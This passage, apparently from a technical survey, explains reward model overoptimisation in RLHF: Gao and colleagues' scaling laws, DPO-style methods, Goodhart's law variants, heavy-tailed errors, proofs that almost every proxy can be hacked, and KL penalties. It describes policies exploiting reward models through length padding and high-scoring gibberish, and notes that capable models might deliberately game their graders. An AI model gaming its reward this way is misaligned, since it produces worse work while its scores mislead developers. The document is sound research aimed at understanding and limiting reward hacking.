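Best-of-10 selects the right answer, but further sampling replaces it with wrong answers that the proxy scores too highly. The gold score doesn't fall steadily because results for a single question are very noisy, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so the "true" reward is wrong on this question.

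### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d = √K, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy K grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, the laws are:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

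In both laws, α sets how much early optimisation improves true quality, and β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Each law has its own coefficients, which depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

True quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where d² is 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

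| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 93% |

The curve is flat near its top. With these coefficients, 64 answers capture 92% of the possible gain, and reaching the peak takes about 22 times as many. Going far past the peak also does little harm. Best-of-n would give worse answers than the starting policy only beyond 25 nats, or some 200 billion answers, which is far more than a developer using this reward model could afford to generate.

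If the reward model is worse and β doubles to 0.4, the peak moves to about 12 answers and is half as high. At 1,400 answers, the whole gain is gone.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, and the gain at that point is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, log d is 1.5, which puts the peak at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. The gain returns to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances simply by continuing to train, as the 250-nat summarising policy did. (The coefficients in these two examples are invented separately, so the two maximum gains say nothing about which method is better.)

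The peak here depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so it is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Doubling β from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 1.6.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms to summarise their data. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right near the starting point, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse to high KL divergences.

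### How well the laws predict, and what moves the peak

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n law on data they had not used to choose its form. They settled on the form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The law predicted the new gold scores accurately. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients at low KL divergence and extrapolated to higher values. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the data at those higher values when they chose the formula.

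The proxy score was harder to model. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula fitted it well enough to extrapolate.

**Reward model size.** With larger proxy reward models, true quality peaked higher and after more optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly following the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and estimate where the peak would be for a larger one.

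**Comparison data.** Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on unseen pairs. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The threshold of about 2,000 could well be higher with noisier human labels.

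Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through a bigger network or more data, but found only weak evidence for this. Another way to use labels is to collect fresh comparisons of the optimised policy's own answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that this reduces overoptimisation, with the improvement levelling off after about three rounds.

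**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's flaws sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by current standards. They also warn that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

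### Why a KL budget does not transfer between methods

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n both while true quality rises and while it falls, because the two methods search differently. In best-of-n, K grows slowly, roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the policy left by the previous step, and without a penalty K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer who knows that true quality peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n therefore knows very little about when to stop PPO.

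The proxy score is a better common scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar result with human judgements. At a given average reward, labellers rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

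### Direct alignment algorithms

Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, do not use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and falls in much the same way, even though there seems to be no proxy score for the policy to exploit.

All of these algorithms work on one quantity, the margin. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the margin is

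m = η log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − η log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

Each term is an implicit reward, DPO's expression for an answer's reward. The margin is positive when training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's.

The algorithms differ in the loss they attach to the margin:

| Algorithm | Loss | Effect of a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | The loss keeps falling, so training keeps widening the margin |
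| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss is zero, so the pair stops affecting training |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss rises again, so training pulls the margin back to 1 |

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same kind of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used. They tried seven values of η for each algorithm. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the human-written one, and the researchers used this win rate in place of the true reward.

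For all three algorithms, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most runs with a weak KL constraint gave their best summaries after a quarter of one pass through the comparisons, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference model. The decline therefore did not need repeated passes over the same data, whereas ordinary overfitting often does. IPO moved the policy less far at a given η and was less prone to overoptimisation.

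The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data support a curve that rises and then falls as √K increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. *RePO* (2025), a later paper on a simplified algorithm, fitted the same law to GPT-4 win rates. It used the average margin in place of d because its method has no reference policy from which to measure a KL divergence.

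Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and under IPO its quality declined little or not at all. Size probably mattered more because the policy doubles as the reward model in direct alignment, so a larger policy is also a better reward model. Gao and colleagues had kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy.

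Length was one of the features the models exploited. The implicit reward of smaller models followed the length of their own answers more closely. A length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature involved.

The usual training statistics did not show when quality began to fall. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at picking out preferred answers both had little relation to the win rate. For IPO they were weakly related to it, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the win rate. Developers have also worried that training often lowers the probability of preferred answers as well as rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as this happened and fell only past a certain point,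 so the drop in probability alone does not indicate damage. To choose a stopping point, a developer has to generate answers at several stages of training and have someone judge them.

GPT-4 is an imperfect and biased judge, and the main results come from short summaries by small models. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma 2, a newer 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and on a dataset that compares dialogue responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

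### Tests with newer models and with human ratings

Two papers from autumn 2026 re-examine the curve, one with newer models and the other with human ratings. Neither uses human judges to measure the part where quality falls.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the synthetic design on a larger scale. The gold model was NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smallest of which was 200 times the size of Gao and colleagues' smallest proxy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on code, mathematics and other topics, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Some of the labels followed the gold score exactly, and others included random noise of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes.

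Aouad and colleagues fitted a law in which the gain grows with √K until the amount of comparison data caps it. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for all three proxy sizes, with and without noise, and for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the answers. The square-root rise therefore carries over to newer models and more varied prompts. Because the law levels off at the cap and never falls, the fit does not show how quickly quality declines after the peak.

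Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, examined the start of the curve, where optimisation is still slight. They used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. In some tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores served as the true quality. In others, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. They gave more weight to the texts with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed, without training a model.

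For small K they proved that the gain is approximately

A√K + BK

which has the same form as the best-of-n law, with A for α and B for −β. The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, moving 0.1 nats should raise quality by about 0.22 standard deviations. B depends on how quality varies among the texts with extreme proxy scores, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves. If B is negative, the gains start to level off, but Choi and colleagues caution that this doesn't predict an eventual decline.

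They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the human ratings of the rest. The predictions were more accurate with both terms than with A alone. A developer could thus use a few hundred texts with repeated ratings to estimate the gain from gentle optimisation beforehand.

However, the tests stop at K = 0.10, and even choosing the better of two answers moves the policy further than that, by 0.19 nats according to the usual formula. Training may also gain less than the formula suggests. When Choi and colleagues ran DPO on a real model and scored the results with a fixed reward model instead of people, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence.

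## Why optimising an imperfect reward can lower quality

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted describe how quality rises and falls, but they don't explain the fall. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. It goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The adage covers several kinds of failure, and not all of them make answers worse. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of these failures into four types, shown here with examples from language models.

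| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some noise | The top-scoring answer is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, and the policy goes past it |
| Causal | The proxy tracks something that accompanies the goal without causing it | Informative answers tend to be long, and the policy adds words without information |
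| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A capable model works out what its grader overrates and supplies it |

### Selection on noise

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent random error, r̂ = r* + e, where r* and e are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41, so best-of-16 raises it by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so true quality rises by about 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error. The proxy reward therefore usually overestimates the quality of the selected response, an effect known as the winner's curse.

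Gao and colleagues give the general formula. When both averages are 0, it is:

expected r* given r̂ = r̂ · Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(e))

The fraction is 1/2 in this example and would be 1/4 if the error had three times the variance of quality. It is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. At n = 1,000, the proxy gain is about 4.6 and the true gain about 2.3. The scores overstate the improvement, but sampling more still produces better answers on average. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why quality falls in experiments.

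*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, treats regressional failure as the easiest type to overcome, because Bayesian statistics corrects for it. In the example, the correction halves every score, which removes the overestimate but leaves the same answer ranked first. The correction can change which answer ranks first only when some scores are noisier than others. If quality has variance 1, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75. An answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

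### Unfamiliar answers and misleading features

Extremal failure can make quality decline. Suppose quality rises by 1 point for every 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by 1 point for every further 100. All the answers in the comparison data have between 50 and 250 words. A reward model that learns to give 1 point per 100 words scores every answer in that data correctly. Training a policy against this reward model makes its answers longer, which improves them up to 300 words and then makes them worse. At 600 words, the proxy reward is 6 and the quality is 0.

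A test on held-out answers of ordinary length would not reveal the problem.

Causal failure can also happen at ordinary lengths. Gao and colleagues use the bias towards length as their example. Quality stops rising if the policy's padding is harmless, but falls if the padding annoys readers or crowds out content.

More comparisons of very long answers would correct the extremal error, but correcting the causal error requires comparisons in which the longer answer is often less informative. Best-of-n is probably less exposed to causal failure than training is, because it chooses among answers sampled from the reference policy, and in those samples longer answers still mostly contain more information.

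### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty offers little protection when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of financial returns, produce extreme values far more often than light-tailed ones, such as the normal distribution.

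Their central theorem assumes that the scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then, for any target score and any limit on KL divergence above 0, however small, some policy averages more than the target while staying within the limit. The theorem applies to language models because they build an answer token by token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

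The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability that an answer scores above a threshold t. To gain 5 points of proxy reward, it raises this probability to 5/t, so those answers alone contribute at least 5 points to the average. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for three kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t in the new policy | Cost if the tail shrinks as 1/t³ | Cost if it shrinks as e^(−t) | Cost if scores are normal |
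|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats | 250 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats | 2,500 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 nats | 5.0 nats | 2.5 million nats |

With the heavy tail (third column), the policy can exploit rarer and more extreme answers while departing less from the reference policy. It behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but very occasionally writes an answer with an enormous score.

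If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have almost the same average quality. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" because optimisation fails to improve true quality. The theorem doesn't imply that the answers become harmful.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the best policy under the KL penalty can reach any level of true quality as the penalty weakens. This holds if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution. They found much the same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error without using KL divergence. That result, which needs slightly stronger conditions, applies to a rule that accepts any answer scoring above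 a threshold and then raises the threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops this classification without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

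#### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on the random strings were. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a real reference policy produces text, not random tokens.

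Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best string it found scored only about 2 points above the Llama model's average, and that model would almost never write it. A policy that produced the string 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy and would gain less than 0.03 points.

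The tests cover two small models from 2023 or earlier, and no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that scored far higher, but an ordinary reference policy is very unlikely to produce it. A policy trained to produce it would therefore diverge too far from the reference policy, whereas the theorem requires extreme rewards at little divergence.

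Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the theorem only shows that bad policies with high scores exist, and training might not find them. A developer can also remove the problem by bounding the reward, for example with a check that returns 1 or 0, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding is a mistake when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

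### Errors that depend on quality

Quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the tests suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, which would permit unlimited improvement if they were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

In an example adapted from their paper, quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average 0 at every level of quality, yet stricter selection makes the accepted answers worse. Their average quality falls from about 0.74 when the score must exceed 1 to about 0.34 when it must exceed 3. Answers with quality above 3 are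 so rare that most answers scoring above 3 are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

If the error is independent, with the same distribution for every answer, a better answer is always more likely to get a high score than a worse one. Best-of-n and the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective therefore can't lower average quality below the reference policy's, even if the error has heavy tails. When a heavily optimised policy writes worse answers than the model it started from, as OpenAI's summarising policy did at 250 nats, either its reward model's errors favour bad answers or the training has gone wrong in some other way.

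### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no imperfect proxy is safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no set of cleaned rooms earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another set.

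The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, so its expected reward is 0.6 on both measures. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, so its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

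Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted average over what a policy does, so a policy can be adjusted to do slightly less of one behaviour and slightly more of another, in any ratio. If the relative values of any behaviours differ between the two rewards, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't help, because their probabilities can still vary.

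Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite. The original theorem's condition for this was slightly too weak, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it. A language model samples its answers from probabilities that can be adjusted continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one.

Under this definition, one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no training run would ever move between them. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what concerns developers. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if optimising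 it yields a policy worse than the reference policy.

### How much quality a set of comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues used the amount of comparison data to derive a limit on how much a developer can gain from an imperfect reward before quality starts to fall. Skalse and colleagues' result does not include such a limit.

Their model contains a large pool of possible answers. The true reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, and chose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks relevant answers without any information about their rewards, so its answers are average. Any policy that learns from the comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy then satisfies:

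average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from an entropy inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. With normal rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

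gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side reaches its minimum of σ√(2K). Even with a perfect reward model, a policy that stays close to its starting point can put only slightly more probability on the best answers.

The part with M comes from counting the compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so their expected reward is the average. At best, the data determine the exact reward of every compared answer, and the policy picks the highest. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which gives the second limit. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of giving an average answer instead.

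The ceiling rises slowly with more data because it depends on the amount of data through a logarithm. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 4.17σ to 5.16σ, or by about 24%. The KL divergence beyond which the amount of data becomes the tighter limit rises from 8.7 to 13.3 nats.

With a large budget, the developer can come within a factor of √2 of this ceiling by comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers. The comparisons rank the whole group, so a policy can select from the top of it. Random errors in the labels reduce the guaranteed gain but do not change how it depends on K and M.

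#### The experiment

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets covered more prompts. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each proxy, found the n for which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted the answers by the exponential of their proxy score, which imitates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

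They fitted four formulas, each with two free coefficients, to these peaks. The table shows the share of variation that each formula explained under direct reweighting. The last column gives the p-value of a test comparing the predictions of √log M and log M. A value below 0.05 would conventionally count as a real difference.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M | p-value, √log M against log M |
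|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 99.1% | 98.8% | 79.5% | 56.4% | 1.000 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 94.7% | 94.9% | 76.7% | 52.7% | 0.708 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 95.3% | 94.8% | 73.4% | 50.2% | 1.000 |
| 4B, exact labels | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% | 0.002 |

Best-of-n gave nearly the same fits. The peak clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With exact labels, the test favoured √log M for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter proxies but could not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences were reversed, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

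The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M and would differ modestly beyond it. Going from 600 to 30 million comparisons would raise peak quality by 74% more than the rise measured from 600 to 300,000 if quality follows log M, and by 59% more if it follows √log M. Under either formula, more data of the same kind would improve peak quality only a little.

The experiment supports the shape of the law better than the mechanism behind it. In the theory, a policy gains only by choosing answers that appeared in the comparisons, but all the test prompts and answers in the experiment were new, so the whole gain came from the reward model generalising. The theory represents generalisation only through p, which nobody measured. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. On the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed towards low values.

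#### A ceiling without a fall

The bound limits how far quality can rise, but it does not predict that quality will fall. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM) and warn that raising it further risks overoptimisation, but their model includes a proxy for which that risk doesn't exist.

That proxy is the expected true reward of each answer given the comparisons. For any policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward. An answer that never appeared in a comparison gets an average score, so it can't be selected because of an unlucky overestimate. Increasing K may stop improving the average true reward, but it can't lower it.

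An ideal proxy would score each answer by its expected true reward given the evidence, which applies the Bayesian correction for noise to the whole reward model. Optimising this proxy would not lower expected quality, so the fall in real experiments must come from the ways trained reward models differ from it. A network trained on comparisons gives confident scores even to answers unlike any in its data, whereas the ideal proxy would score them closer to average. Developers can't compute the ideal proxy for real language, because they would need to know how true rewards are distributed over all possible answers.

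### Unlimited optimisation of a fixed reward

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a closely related model and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a reward fixed in advance. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them.

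Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. The first acts without any information and is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. The second is a superintelligent agent that maximises an arbitrary reward, which is dangerous because it rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two agents.

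Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that the proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability v slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary reward. D is large when v is close to 0, which means that safe outcomes are very rare. Dividing by a accounts for the reward having to identify many safe outcomes if any given one is usually out of reach.

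For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 2.3 billion bits. Human comparisons could hardly provide that much, since each supplies at most 1 bit, but 290 megabytes of text could hold it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might need millions or billions of outcomes. In the theorem, however, D depends on how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, which may take much less information than describing one in full.

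The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where *a* is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that *a* stays tiny if either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

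That is doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. In their own example of an agent that manages software for a power grid, the grid keeps running as before if the agent does nothing. "The grid keeps running" covers a vast number of detailed outcomes, and the agent can almost always reach one of them. For such a group, a is close to 1, and the bound in the example shrinks from billions of bits to about 2.

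The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because people form many of their preferences in the world they live in. The theorem is best read as describing an extreme case, in which the agent can't generalise from one kind of outcome to another and nothing limits its optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also note that today's systems usually stop training before deployment and don't explicitly maximise a reward afterwards.

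Marklund and colleagues' model predicts a collapse and Aouad and colleagues' model does not, because they assume different starting points. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the reference policy's answers are average for the pool, so a badly informed choice does not lower quality on average. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the starting behaviour is far better than a typical outcome that an optimiser could reach. Language models fit the second assumption better, because a reference policy writes fluent text and almost every other string of tokens is nonsense. The reference policy therefore contains information about quality that the reward lacks, and a policy that moves far enough away loses that information.

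Marklund and colleagues' last theorem uses this information. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent near the best uninformed policies, just as the penalty in RLHF keeps a model near its reference policy. With this penalty, some combination of proxy reward and penalty strength improves on the starting point, however few bits the designer can supply, provided that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists but gives no way to find it.

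## Training methods that limit how far the model moves

To keep a policy near its reference policy, developers must choose what to penalise and how strongly. RLHF normally penalises KL divergence. Some newer methods use a divergence that grows much faster when rare answers become common, and one uses a signal from inside the network.

### The KL penalty step by step

During PPO, the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score for each answer:

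r̂(x, y) − η · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With η = 0.05, an answer loses 0.23 points if it has become 100 times more probable than it was under the reference policy, and gains points if it has become less probable. The average penalty over the policy's own answers equals η times the KL divergence.

Written out in full, the exact solution from the first section is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

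where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that no other policy has a higher average penalised score, solve this equation for the reward, as DPO does, which gives r̂ = η log(π*/π_ref) + η log Z. Putting this expression into the penalised score and averaging over answers from π turns the objective into

η log Z(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

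A very large η keeps the policy at π_ref, and an η near zero makes it always give the highest-scoring answer. The change between these extremes can be abrupt, for example when the reference policy gives one answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others.

| η | Probability of that answer under π* | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.001 |
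| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 9.2 |

### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths on a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, with no measurable difference between penalised and unpenalised policies, which suggests that the penalty did not steer training towards better answers. It only made the gold score settle earlier. They likened this to early stopping, which means ending an unpenalised run before quality falls. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs did reach a higher proxy score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

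Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run. PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

In later experiments, the KL penalty clearly improved results at the end of training. In the RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the median score to 9.16, and training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to those of its starting model. The win rate of plain PPO fell sharply late in training, while that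 of PPO with a KL penalty held steady.

These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compare policies after a full training run rather than at equal KL divergence. The *Correlated Proxies* figure also comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Stopping the unpenalised runs early might have worked as well.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large error

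KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an answer that has become 10,000 times more probable adds only about 13 times as much to the average as one that has doubled in probability.

Suppose the reference policy writes one answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 20 points too high but scores all others correctly. A new policy writes the answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The reward model now overrates the new policy by 0.2 points on average, yet the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.08 nats, less than half the divergence produced by choosing the better of two answers. With η = 0.05, the penalty is 0.004 points. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors covers the limiting case of this problem.

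The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself. Write w for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Then

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π_ref of (w − 1)²

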